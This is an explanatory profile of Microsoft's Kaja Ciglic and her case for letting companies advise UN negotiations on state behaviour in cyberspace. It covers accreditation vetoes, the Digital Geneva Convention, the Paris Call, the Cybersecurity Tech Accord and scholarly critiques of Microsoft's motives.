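# Kaja Ciglic on the role of companies in international technology and AI rules

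## Who is Kaja Ciglic, and which rules does she try to shape?

Kaja Ciglic is Senior Director of Digital Diplomacy at Microsoft and heads the company's Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy team. She works on the rules for how states behave towards one another online, and she argues that companies, civil society groups and academics should be heard when governments negotiate them, an approach usually called multistakeholder diplomacy. Most of these rules are voluntary, non-binding expectations known as cyber norms. Governments discuss them mainly at the United Nations, where diplomats use the term "information and communications technologies", or ICTs.

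### Career

Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*, an undated interview that was online by May 2026, gives Ciglic's current title. Her colleague Nemanja Malisevic, interviewed with her, has the same title and helps lead the team. Ciglic already had this title in August 2021, when Microsoft's policy blog published the earliest of three posts that carry it under her name.

She came to the post through the company's security policy work. ITU's *Kaja Ciglic*, an early biography on the site of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists her as a Senior Cybersecurity Strategist dealing with critical infrastructure, information sharing and incident response. By 2017 she was a director, and she went on to lead Microsoft's international cybersecurity policy. Before Microsoft she worked in public affairs at the consultancy APCO Worldwide. She is on the steering committee of the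 Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a body that coordinates cybersecurity training and aid. According to its profile, GFCE's *Kaja Ciglic*, she ran APCO's technology practice in Seattle and had earlier handled pan-European campaigns and clients' regulatory and antitrust problems in Brussels. She has two degrees from the London School of Economics, one in international relations and history and the other in European politics.

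### The UN talks on state behaviour

Russia first brought cybersecurity to the UN in 1998, with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) met between 2004 and 2021, according to Digital Watch's online guide to the negotiations, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Each was a small group of experts chosen by states, with no seats for companies.

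The GGEs produced the core of today's rules. In 2013, states affirmed for the first time that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, according to *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* by the think tank interface. Two years later, a GGE of 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms. For example, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or harm the systems of its computer emergency response teams. The norms are not legally binding, and no UN body rules on breaches.

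The next GGE ended in 2017 without a consensus report. In *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention*, Ciglic (2017) wrote that the UN track had hit a dead end. In 2018 the General Assembly split the talks in two. A resolution sponsored by the United States continued the GGE, and one sponsored by Russia set up an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any state could join. The two bodies covered much the same questions until 2021. A second OEWG, chaired by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025.

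Opinions of that report differ. *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the group's conclusion a success and an important moment for collective action. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls the report a "watered-down text" in which states put off adopting a checklist for carrying out the existing norms and left open whether to write new ones. States did agree on a permanent successor to the group, the Global Mechanism, which spared them another round of rival forums.

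The Global Mechanism first met on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Old quarrels continued at the meeting, where Russia opened the discussion by disputing how the UN secretariat had handled López's nomination, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The first full plenary followed from 20 to 24 July. The mechanism runs on a five-year cycle, with a plenary each year and a review conference in the fifth. It has two working groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build their defences. These groups can only make recommendations to the plenary, and the UN has scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

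A separate Ad Hoc Committee negotiated the UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which binds the states that ratify it. The convention covers crime and cooperation between police forces and courts, whereas the GGEs and the OEWG dealt with what states do to each other. States disagree about where to draw this line. During the last OEWG session, Digital Watch reported, Russia, China and Iran wanted to leave cybercrime to the specialised forums, while the EU, the United States and others replied that criminal gangs often work together with states. They compromised on a sentence saying that crime could potentially affect international peace.

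### How a company works inside talks among states

Companies have no right to negotiate in any of these forums. Malisevic explains in the Microsoft interview that only states can propose a treaty or ask for a change to an agreement or report. If Microsoft wants to add or remove a sentence, it has to convince a government that the change serves a common interest, and that government's delegation then has to argue for it as its own position. The team therefore spends its time with foreign ministries, one at a time or in groups. Malisevic says this was never meant to take decisions away from states, and that industry and civil society should have "a voice, not a vote", a phrase he borrows from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

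In the same interview, Ciglic says that many countries in the middle mainly want practical tools for immediate security or development problems, and may agree to anything that looks helpful even if it later harms freedom of speech. That helps explain why a team of "diplomats" also runs crisis simulations and training for governments. The team also works outside the UN. Microsoft helped create the Oxford Process, which tries to clarify how existing international law applies to cyber operations, and it is working with the International Committee of the Red Cross on a digital emblem, an online counterpart to the red cross that marks protected hospitals and aid workers.

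Microsoft uses the word "diplomat", but its May 2026 job advertisement for a director on the team, *Director, Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy Team (CPD)*, asked for an experienced "government affairs professional", preferably with five or more years of influencing public policy or political campaigns. Government affairs is the usual corporate term for lobbying. This team differs mostly in that it lobbies foreign ministries and UN delegations, and much of what it asks for would restrain states rather than regulate or deregulate Microsoft's products. Malisevic openly says that the work helps Microsoft do business, because people use cyberspace more when they trust it.

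The rules of the Global Mechanism, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), give companies only a limited formal role. A company applies for non-objection accreditation, which it receives unless a state objects. An objecting state must tell the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then consults informally for up to three months, and can put the accreditation to the members for confirmation only if there is consensus to do so. In practice, a single government can keep an applicant out by maintaining its objection, as happened to Microsoft in earlier UN talks. Accreditation lasts for the five-year cycle. An accredited company may attend plenaries, submit papers and speak in dedicated sessions. It may also speak after the states if time remains and the chair permits. Its contributions must be technical and apolitical. Negotiation and decision-making remain "exclusive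 prerogatives of Member States".

Access to the two working groups was still unsettled after the March session. Canada and like-minded states read the 2025 agreement as allowing governments to nominate outside experts to brief the groups and other organisations to take part throughout, according to Digital Watch. Iran held that the plenary's accreditation rules apply to the working groups too, and Russia wanted member states to approve each outside briefer case by case. This matters to companies because the detailed discussion is supposed to happen in the working groups.

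### The Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft's first large initiative was meant to produce binding law. On 14 February 2017, Smith told the RSA Conference, a security industry gathering in San Francisco, that the world needed a Digital Geneva Convention. The new treaty would protect civilians from cyberattacks by states in peacetime, as the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them in wartime.

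Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposed that states refrain from cyberattacks on private companies and critical infrastructure, and from hacking to steal intellectual property. States would help companies detect and recover from attacks. They would also report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them, which would have deprived intelligence services of a tool they used. Smith also wanted an independent organisation, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Company experts would have had a permanent part in establishing whether a state had broken the rules, a stronger role than being heard before states decide.

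Ciglic's essay of that year is her fullest account of how such a treaty might come about. States would first have to say what their existing commitments mean, for example what counts as "malicious activity". With advice from companies and civil society, they would add a few norms where protection for civilians is unclear. They would then have to follow the norms and penalise states that broke them, through sanctions or public condemnation, until the practice became customary international law. A binding convention would come only after that, and Ciglic accepted most experts' view that it would probably take decades.

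States have never negotiated the proposed Digital Geneva Convention. In December 2017, Microsoft and the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats, held a session on the idea at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The Forum's session report, *A Digital Geneva Convention to Protect Cyberspace* (2017), lists Ciglic as an online moderator. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Roundtable discussion*, the predominant view was that states were unlikely to adopt such a convention in the climate at the time, and some participants thought it undesirable.

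States are still discussing a binding treaty at the UN, but with different sponsors. Russia and like-minded states propose a convention on "international information security". The EU strongly opposes it, as interface notes, and most countries see no need for a new binding instrument. In the Microsoft interview, Ciglic objects to the Russian term because "information security" covers content as well as infrastructure, so a treaty on it becomes a question of free speech. Her 2017 essay specified that Microsoft's convention would not restrict online content.

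### The Paris Call

With the UN talks stalled, Microsoft turned to a declaration that companies could sign. It helped launch the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, presented on 12 November 2018. In *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018), Microsoft counted 370 signatories on the first day, including 51 governments and more than 200 companies and business associations.

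The text, published by the French Foreign Ministry, commits supporters to work together on nine aims. Some repeat Smith's earlier requests that states prevent attacks that cause significant or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure, and prevent the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Others are to protect elections and the "public core" of the internet, the shared infrastructure everyone relies on. A few apply to industry, including making products more secure over their whole life and stopping private firms from "hacking back" at their attackers. The text drops the harder demands of 2017. It creates no investigating body, and it encourages responsible disclosure of software flaws instead of imposing a duty to report them.

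The Call is also non-binding, as the Government of Canada's *Paris Call* (2020) states. German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a sympathetic brief produced with Microsoft in early 2021, conceded that compliance was voluntary and that nobody monitored it. It also found that Africa and Asia were underrepresented and that the United States, China, India and Russia had not joined. The United States joined in November 2021, together with the EU. Few other governments have joined since the brief, which counted 79 states in February 2021. The initiative's own site, Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace*, gives 81. The name has recently been used for other subjects, appearing on a February 2025 report about AI by Rice and Lindsey Curtet, *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*.

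Governments and companies signed the same text in the Paris Call, which the Digital Geneva Convention could not achieve. They did so because the Paris Call committed them to much less, and there is no tool for telling whether signing it changed anyone's behaviour.

### The public record

Ciglic's views appear in a modest number of essays, blog posts, interviews and panel answers, plus one journal article. In nearly all of them she speaks for Microsoft. Her 2017 essay moves between "I believe" and "Microsoft believes" without distinguishing them, and a reader cannot tell where, if anywhere, she disagrees with her employer. She wrote two of the longer pieces with a Microsoft colleague, John Hering: *The future of cyberspace* (2020), an essay for a series on peace operations, and *A multi-stakeholder foundation for peace in cyberspace* (2021), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. She gave the recent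 interview jointly with Malisevic, who made several of its clearest statements, including those on the limits of a company's role.

Her shorter remarks can lack substance. In *The 5×5*, an expert panel published by the Atlantic Council, Handler (2021) asked her why some technology companies have diplomacy teams. She answered that life is moving online and the field will grow in importance. It was another panellist, Elaine Korzak of Stanford, who observed that a company may see an interest in shaping the resulting regulation.

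There is very little from Ciglic on AI. In the last answer of the Microsoft interview, she says the company must keep making sense of AI in cybersecurity and diplomacy, and mentions RAISE, a UN-led roundtable on AI and security. Her team's page, Microsoft's *Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy*, lists much more AI work by the team, including a 2024 exercise with the US government on responding to AI security incidents, but has no statement from her.

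## Why does she want companies in the room when states write the rules?

Ciglic has not set out her case for company participation in any single text. The same claims return, however, in what she wrote and said between 2017 and 2025. Together they form an argument with four premises:

1. The internet crosses borders, so no government can secure it alone.
2. Private companies build and run much of it.
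3. Those companies see attacks early, and in numbers that governments do not.
4. Talks among states alone are slow, and they shut out people who know how the technology works.

She concludes that states should hear companies, civil society groups and academics before they agree on rules.

### How she built the argument

In the four steps towards a treaty that Ciglic proposed in 2017, companies help inform the new norms and governments enforce them. She also sets out three principles for the whole process. It should be open and represent governments, the tech sector, civil society and academia. It should involve every part of the world, not just the "usual suspects". And it should not disappear into committees that "hide behind technical language", because the public needs to see what is happening to hold governments and the tech sector to account. Ciglic does not spell out in the essay that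 states alone decide, whereas Microsoft does in its later statements.

In their 2020 essay, Ciglic and Hering tried to explain why negotiations lag behind events such as NotPetya, a 2017 attack that began in Ukraine, spread around the world and, by a White House estimate, cost more than $10 billion. Attackers are hard to identify and harder to connect to a government. Without borders online, it is also difficult to say where acceptable behaviour ends. They argued that governments have to coordinate closely with industry because private firms led the internet's development. They wanted to "revamp the existing architecture of international governance" and bring the right participants into "new systems and structures". This goes further than asking for a hearing in the existing UN forums, although they did not describe the new structures.

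In the abstract of their 2021 journal article, Ciglic and Hering describe the UN working groups since 2004 as largely exclusive to a small number of states. They contrast these with five initiatives begun outside the UN since 2018, including the Paris Call and the Let's Talk Cyber dialogues, and ask how the next UN talks could make better use of outside voices. Their description of the working groups fits the GGEs well, but it fits the OEWG less well because any state could join that group from 2019.

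On the Atlantic Council panel that Handler convened the same year, Ciglic called cyber diplomacy "the first real multistakeholder diplomacy". This overstates its novelty, because delegates of employers and workers have voted alongside governments in the International Labour Organization since 1919. Christopher Painter, a former cyber coordinator at the US State Department, told the same panel that cyber diplomacy is essentially a diplomatic tool set applied to cyber problems. Ciglic's case for including companies depends on their knowing things that diplomats do not, whether or not the field is unique.

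Ciglic's evidence for including companies is Microsoft's own data. On 10 July 2025 she told a UN panel in Geneva that the company sees close to 600 million attacks on user identities a day and tracks about 80 trillion signals across its network, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C5* (2025), a record of the session. These totals show scale, but not how much of the information would help a diplomat draft a norm. Some governments give her better support. At the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026, Oman said that private experts can identify threats using information that governments do not always have, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a set of machine-generated transcripts. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting, New Zealand said that a small and remote country does not always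 have ready access to outside experts.

The claim about slowness is weaker. In 2025 Ciglic attributed the incremental pace partly to states' wish for consensus, and the 2020 essay also cited geopolitics. Including companies would remove neither cause. They might save diplomats from a technical mistake, but Russia and the United States would still have to agree. Her complaint about closed talks has more force, because without companies present, a delegation that lacks its own experts depends on what other governments tell it.

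### "A voice, not a vote"

Ciglic used Smith's phrase herself on the July 2025 panel. It leaves the whole decision with states, so a company could not block a consensus, and governments could hear its advice and then ignore it. In the Microsoft interview, Malisevic asks that states hear outside experts before they decide. In 2025, Ciglic asked for the opportunity for a continuous conversation, which is somewhat more.

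The phrase leaves open who should have a voice. In 2026 Estonia, acting for the EU, objected to the accreditation of Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company. Estonia publicly gave three reasons: the company's group holds a licence administered by the FSB, the Russian security service; the company has reportedly supported the FSB as a client; and the EU has sanctioned the group. But a large Russian security firm also sees attacks that governments miss, so Ciglic's premises apply to it as well as to Microsoft. Anyone who accepts the EU's objection therefore needs a further test for admitting companies, such as distance from a government's own cyber operations. Russia could try to use that test against American firms, and Malisevic himself notes that Microsoft has many government customers.

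The timing of outside input is also unsettled. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the July 2026 plenary gave 14 accredited organisations four minutes each in a dedicated session, and two had been able to speak the day before, after the debate on threats. In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) argue that advice has less effect once a text has taken shape, because delegations have by then settled their positions. Both work for organisations that states refused in 2026, but their point reasonably applies to any negotiation.

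Nobody has to respond to what a company says, though some states do. After the 14 statements, Mexico asked which existing tools would help a developing country apply the norms, and several organisations replied right away. The mechanism's rules don't require any record of how states used outside expertise. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* proposes including one in plenary statements and working group reports, so that others can judge whether the expertise mattered.

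### Why some states object

Governments have a serious case for limiting these talks to states. They are responsible for national defence, the norms are addressed to them, and other states hold them to account for breaches. A company has none of these responsibilities, and critics add that it has commercial interests.

China made the argument most fully in July 2026. It supports the participation of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in principle, provided they follow the agreed procedures. It said that states wanting to learn from NGOs could meet them in another conference room and adopt whatever they find useful at home, but that the mechanism exists to reach conclusions every state can accept. China therefore wants the plenary's accreditation rules to cover the two working groups too, and warned that the groups would otherwise become little more than a workshop or a side event. Cuba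 and Iran took the same position on the rules. The United Kingdom replied that the groups are informal and need no accreditation, and pointed to an OEWG meeting in May 2024 where unaccredited organisations had contributed.

China's argument exposes a gap in Ciglic's, because companies may have valuable knowledge without needing to present it inside the negotiation. Germany, for example, recommended to the plenary a study by interface, a think tank that had not been allowed to attend. The best answer is that governments have unequal access to experts. Wealthy governments can call in their own companies and pay for research, as Hakmeh and Kaspar point out, while poorer ones rely on the UN meeting to reach such experts. Kiribati accepted that any state may object to an applicant, but said that the excluded organisations are often the partners small island states depend on most.

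States also disagree about what the rules should cover. Ciglic's complaint that the Russian term "information security" covers content as well as infrastructure extends to China's definition. A company that runs servers, cables and software can appear as a technical adviser in talks about them, but a foreign company is a party to a political dispute if the talks concern what information may circulate in a country. In July 2026, the United States made it easier to see companies as parties to that dispute when it defended their participation by saying that cyberspace was the creation of private "Western companies that also happen to champion freedom of expression".

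Russia explained its objections at the same meeting. It said that every state has the right to refuse an applicant, and that the agreed rules require outside participants to be objective and stay out of politics. It said the organisations it had refused did not meet this standard because they practised "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or spread propaganda against states, and it saw no use in their taking part. It also complained that other governments had rejected Russian NGOs, and asked why. Nicaragua also defended the right to object, and said that organisations active against certain states would find it difficult to contribute impartially.

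Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is a large part of what a company like Microsoft can offer. In July 2025 Ciglic said that some states tolerate criminals who attack other countries from their territory, or even take part, and that Microsoft regards this as a violation of the norm of due diligence. A company that says such things in public is likely to fail Russia's test, however good its evidence. Estonia answered that criticizing a state's conduct is not propaganda, and that states may rebut criticism but should not use vetoes to silence it. Russia's explanation also did not say what each organisation had done. Poland named one of the organisations, a research centre on international law at the University of Łódź, and denied that the centre makes political attributions.

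A year earlier, Ciglic had argued that companies operate the systems and civil society groups see the effects of attacks, so both have information that states need. Many governments acknowledge this but do not create formats for that conversation, and in her view a veto "blocks a level of transparency". Malisevic is blunter in the Microsoft interview, saying that Russia and its allies want treaties that "protect states from people". He may be right about their motives, but this is a political judgement, and it will hardly persuade a government that already regards Microsoft as a Western actor.

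### How one government can keep a company out

The 2026 round shows how non-objection accreditation works in practice. The dates come from the chair's report to the July plenary:

1. Organisations applied to the UN secretariat between 7 and 30 April.
2. The secretariat sent the applications to all member states, which had until noon New York time on 20 May to object in writing. Without an objection, an application counted as approved.
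3. On 1 June the chair sent member states a letter with the information she had received on the objections, and posted it on the mechanism's web page.
4. She consulted the eight states concerned and invited them to talk to the organisations. They maintained their objections.
5. On 20 July she reported this to the plenary, where states exchanged views. She had no additional accreditations to announce.

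The rules published by UNODA require consensus to overturn a refusal, so in effect the objecting state has to give way. The organisation has no formal appeal. When states negotiated these rules, Canada and Chile, backed by a group of 41 states, proposed a majority vote as a last resort, according to interface's *Position Statement*. The *Position Statement* also called for states to be required to give specific reasons. The final rules include neither the vote nor that requirement, but they do provide for consultations by the chair and a debate on objections, which Canada considers improvements on the OEWG.

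Ciglic said in July 2025 that Microsoft applies every time and is blocked "every single time", usually by one country, sometimes by two and most recently by three. She did not name the countries. In 2022 states vetoed Microsoft's application to the second OEWG, along with those of Chatham House, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and FIRST, an association of incident response teams. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* reports that 54 of 86 applicants were successful, in addition to 17 organisations that already had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council.

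SC Media's *Major tech groups nonprofits iced out of UN working group* reported that the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry alliance that Microsoft helped to found, was also rejected in that round. An analyst whose think tank was among the 32 rejected applicants told the outlet that Russia and Ukraine cast most of the vetoes. Russia mostly objected to Western organisations, and Ukraine largely to those based in or aligned with Russia.

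Sources disagree on the 2026 figures. Hakmeh and Kaspar report that states blocked 50 of 92 applicants and that Russia alone objected to 43, and the Netherlands gave the same numbers in the plenary. The EU counted 70 applicants. Its delegate said that states had objected to 50 of them, but the written version, EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), gives 43. NAIIS, an accredited Russian information security association, also gives 70 applicants and attributes the number to the secretariat.

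The two totals may count different groups. The published rules ask organisations with consultative status to declare their interest, and mention the non-objection procedure only for the others. The EU's 70 entities that "applied within the procedure" might therefore leave out 22 organisations with consultative status. But the chair told the plenary that member states had received the requests of both groups and could object to either, and NAIIS describes 70 as the total. The difference remains unexplained, and the choice of total matters for the proportions:

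| | Out of 92 applicants | Out of 70 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by any state (50) | 54% | 71% |
| Objections from Russia (43) | 47% | 61% |

It may also explain why Switzerland said in the plenary that Russia had vetoed almost half of the applicants, while the United Kingdom said it had vetoed more than half. On either count, states refused a majority of the applicants.

Public statements about the round do not show whether Microsoft was among the 50. Microsoft and the Tech Accord both signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), a protest published three days before the plenary. But FIRST and the digital rights group Access Now also signed it, and both had accreditation. Microsoft was not among the 14 speakers in the stakeholder session, but this is weak evidence because accredited organisations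 do not have to ask to speak. FIRST and Chatham House did speak, four years after being vetoed, so a refusal in one forum does not necessarily carry over to the next.

Business still had some representation without Microsoft. An Italian security company spoke, as did the International Chamber of Commerce, which has observer status at the UN and says it represents more than 45 million companies. The Chamber listed ways companies could help, from protecting global supply chains to disclosing software flaws, but it didn't describe any particular attack. A company with Microsoft's data could have been more specific.

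### The cybercrime convention as a test

Ciglic's preferred model is the negotiation of the UN convention against cybercrime. She said in July 2025 that it had "really good modalities" and had applied the principle of a voice without a vote very well. She hoped the future permanent forum on state behaviour would borrow heavily from it. A day later, states concluded the OEWG with rules for that forum that still let a single government keep a company out.

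Glen Prichard of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which served as the secretariat for the convention, told the same panel that the talks had involved 155 states, 21 UN bodies and 139 civil society groups, as well as academics and companies. The talks took more than 421 hours over three years, and the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. So states can agree on a binding text with many outsiders present, which counts against the fear that wide participation makes negotiation unworkable. These figures are no evidence, though, that it made the talks faster.

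The effect of company advice on the text is harder to establish. Microsoft criticised the 2023 draft, yet in her 2025 remarks Ciglic praised the procedure and named no provision that had changed because of company advice. Prichard pointed to a chapter on prevention that calls on states to cooperate with private companies and civil society, but he did not say who had proposed it. To show that access made a difference, Microsoft would need to compare its objections to the 2023 draft with the final text and identify which ones states accepted.

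## What does she say companies owe in return, and what do critics answer?

Ciglic accepts that companies have duties as well as a claim to be heard, and her essays and interviews describe four. Companies should use what they know about threats for the common good and keep the promises they made in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry pact. They should also stop firms that sell hacking tools from exploiting their technology, and stay neutral between their customers. All four duties are voluntary, so their value depends on whether outsiders can check that companies fulfill them and on what happens to companies that don't.

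### The four duties

In the joint interview, Microsoft asked the team's two leaders why the company invests in diplomacy. Malisevic said the business reason was trust, and added that competitors benefit too. Ciglic said that Microsoft has "a responsibility to use our data and insights" to keep the online world safe, and did not mention business.

Malisevic's answer is more informative. A company is likely to keep fulfilling a duty that is also profitable, but Microsoft may stop when the truth about a threat would embarrass it. Ciglic does not say what the company must share, with whom or how soon. Microsoft decides that itself, and outsiders can rarely see what it has held back unless a government investigates.

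The Tech Accord is more specific. Microsoft and 33 other companies launched it in April 2018, and it now has more than 160 members. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Towards Effective Cyber Diplomacy*, a guide for governments from 2021, lists its four principles:

1. Members protect all users and customers everywhere, whether the attacker's motive is criminal or geopolitical.
2. They oppose attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". They guard their products against tampering and do not help governments launch such attacks.
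3. They help users, customers and developers to protect themselves, and support governments and civil society groups that are building up their defences.
4. They work with each other and with like-minded groups, for example on disclosing software flaws and sharing information about threats.

Ciglic and Hering called these principles "a badge of honor" in 2020. They summarize the second as a promise not to knowingly undermine the security of the online environment and to resist tampering. Their summary omits the explicit refusal to help governments launch attacks, which is the promise most likely to hurt a company.

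The accord's members mostly check their own compliance. According to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, they choose their own joint activities and promise to report publicly on progress. Outsiders can easily check one commitment, made in 2019, that each member would adopt a policy on disclosing software flaws by the end of that year. In a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez found no public mechanism for holding members to the other commitments. They contrast the accord with the Global Network Initiative, which deals with privacy and censorship and has independent assessors examine its member companies every two years. Microsoft helped found that initiative in 2008, so it already accepts outside assessment in a related field.

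Ciglic calls cyber mercenaries, private companies that develop and sell hacking tools, a serious global threat. Their best-known product is spyware, which customers use against journalists and dissidents. She points out that the software flaws it exploits could also be used to attack a power or water utility. She says many technology companies have agreed on principles to keep their products out of such operations, and that governments now need to regulate the trade. To that end, Microsoft supports the Pall Mall Process, an initiative led by Britain and France.

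She does not say how anyone would verify that companies do their part, or what would happen to a company that knowingly served a mercenary. She also defines "offensive" capabilities loosely, as irresponsible or illegal uses of technology, but a government that buys spyware for a criminal investigation will consider its purchase responsible and legal. Still, this promise is easier to believe than the others, because mercenaries make their money from flaws in products like Microsoft's.

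The pledge of neutrality dates from 2017. Ciglic wrote that the tech sector should affirm its role as "a neutral Digital Switzerland" that helps customers everywhere and keeps the world's trust. The phrase comes from Smith's speech that February. Neutrality here means defending every customer and helping no government to attack, but it still allows political opinions. Malisevic says that much of the team's work is pushing back against authoritarian visions for cyberspace. Customers can leave a company that breaks the pledge if they find out and have an alternative.

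### Flexible for companies, binding for states

In a submission to the Internet Governance Forum that names Ciglic as the contact, Microsoft (2019) called flexibility a strength for organisations carrying out the agreements they have joined, because handling software flaws is a different job for a large technology company, a bank and a charity. But it wanted governments to face more accountability and norms that would become "more binding". It added that governments had no excuse for not knowing the norms.

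In the same submission, Microsoft criticised binding laws that prescribe too much, naming the EU's NIS Directive and Cybersecurity Act. It gave the example of a law requiring complex passwords, which could hold back safer ways of logging in that need no password. This is a fair point about drafting, since a regulator can require a result and let the company choose the method. However, someone still has to check the result, and Microsoft did not propose who should do so.

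States arguably should be treated more strictly than companies because they attack on purpose, with intelligence services and armies, while a software company usually does harm through carelessness. Companies also answer to courts and regulators at home, whereas no court can easily compel a state. But this argument depends on regulators doing their job, and it is weaker when the company making it also asks regulators to hold back.

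After Microsoft proposed norms in 2015, some officials asked why it had addressed only states, according to the security policy site War on the Rocks. Microsoft's 2016 white paper, *From Articulation to Implementation*, therefore added norms for industry to its offensive and defensive norms for states. Critics then asked why Microsoft was alone in making the case. The Tech Accord partly answered both complaints, because a group of companies signed it and it covers their own conduct.

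The accord also has gaps. Gorwa and Peez observe that it does not cover helping one state attack another, because it protects only "innocent citizens and enterprises". It also does not mention lawful requests for data, which often let a government get what it would otherwise have to steal. Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord* noted in 2018 that the text does not explicitly mention human rights, although many human rights defenders would share the accord's diagnosis of the problem.

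### What Microsoft gains

Scholars use the term "norm entrepreneur" for an actor that promotes a new standard of behaviour and tries to persuade states to adopt it. Early research on norm entrepreneurs outside government focused on campaign groups and usually treated multinational companies as their opponents. Two chapters in *Governing Cyberspace* examine what happens when a company is the norm entrepreneur.

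Gorwa and Peez compare ten years of Microsoft's conduct with a five-stage model of how companies come to accept human rights norms. The first stage of the model, by the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf, is quiet complicity. In 2007 Microsoft became the first partner in PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained user data, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second stage is making concessions, and in December 2013 Microsoft and other companies published an open letter demanding limits on surveillance. In the third stage a company accepts the norm, and Gorwa and Peez cite the industry's push for stronger encryption and Smith's comparison of government snooping to malware. The fourth stage is setting norms for others, which Microsoft began with the Digital Geneva Convention and the Tech Accord. The fifth would be lasting compliance.

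The model also includes a motive, which is that a company that has accepted a costly standard wants its competitors to bear the same cost. Smith said in 2018 that the accord should "create a floor" under the industry. Gorwa and Peez offer this explanation only as one possible reading. The order of events fits it but does not prove that the loss of trust caused the campaign. Google and Apple were in PRISM too, and neither started anything comparable.

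Their second body of evidence is a list of the 110 companies that had joined the accord by July 2019, together with every public statement they could find about joining. Only 40 companies had issued one. Smaller firms in particular used their statements to associate themselves with famous companies, as the Czech antivirus maker Avast did with Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco. The companies also described the accord differently. Some called it an effort against cybercrime, and one compared it to NATO's collective defence clause.

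Gorwa and Peez conclude that the accord draws on the prestige of international law but imposes very little obligation. In their view, Microsoft wants "the seat at the head of the table" in the debate on cyber norms. They also report evidence against a purely cynical reading. Facebook, Cisco and Oracle joined without issuing any statement, which suggests they were not seeking publicity. Gorwa and Peez acknowledge that loose terms make it easier to assemble a broad group, which might accept stricter terms later.

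In the other chapter, Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato examine how Microsoft exerts influence and largely set aside why it does so. They interviewed four company representatives in September and October 2019, read policy papers and press releases, and observed international meetings. They argue that norms come from products, contracts and working relationships as well as treaty texts.

Hurel and Lobato's main example is Microsoft's Transparency Centers, where governments can inspect the source code of the company's products. Through the centers, Microsoft shows governments what a trustworthy supplier is supposed to offer. Few governments may be able to use this access. One interviewee told them that nobody in the government of his or her country had requested the code. Hurel and Lobato suggest that officials may lack the skills to read it.

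Hurel and Lobato reject the idea that a company must be acting either for profit or on principle. One interviewee told them that Microsoft would probably lose clients, especially governments, if it could not show that its products were safe. Their earlier article, *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, had described Microsoft as unusual because companies that promote norms normally start with their own conduct and hope that others in the industry will follow, while Microsoft mainly tries to change what states do. This extends its standing from technical matters into diplomacy.

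Four interviews with company representatives are good evidence of how Microsoft sees itself, but weaker evidence of what it has gained. Neither chapter measures whether the campaign brought the company customers or changed any government's position. The chapters do show that the proposals would have required more of states than of firms, and that Microsoft gained a diplomatic role its competitors lacked.

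### Who else gets a hearing

If states open their talks to companies, those with the money for a diplomacy team will benefit most. Hurel and Lobato saw this first-hand. Microsoft was the only company present at several closed meetings, and after an EU cyber forum in early 2019 it sat in on a side meeting where everyone else came from civil society groups, think tanks or academia. It also funds cybersecurity conferences and has led task forces on norms with governments at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

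Microsoft also has routes into the UN despite the vetoes on its accreditation. By its own account, it contributed to the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which reported in 2019, and it later helped the UN's disarmament research institute launch the RAISE roundtable. This doesn't prove that Microsoft changed any conclusions. But small organisations vetoed by a state seldom have such alternatives, so the vetoes probably harm Microsoft less than they harm the groups excluded alongside it.

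The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the companies' alliance, also advises governments on how to conduct diplomacy. In its 2021 guide, it suggests that states appoint representatives to deal with industry and encourage their own technology firms to join networks such as the accord. This may help a ministry with no cyber diplomats, but it also means that an interested party helps shape the ministry's first ideas about the subject.

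Companies from poorer regions barely figured in the alliance when Gorwa and Peez counted its members:

| Region | Members, July 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | 57% |
| Western Europe | 24 | 22% |
| Eastern Europe | 15 | 14% |
| Asia | 4 | 4% |
| South America | 4 | 4% |

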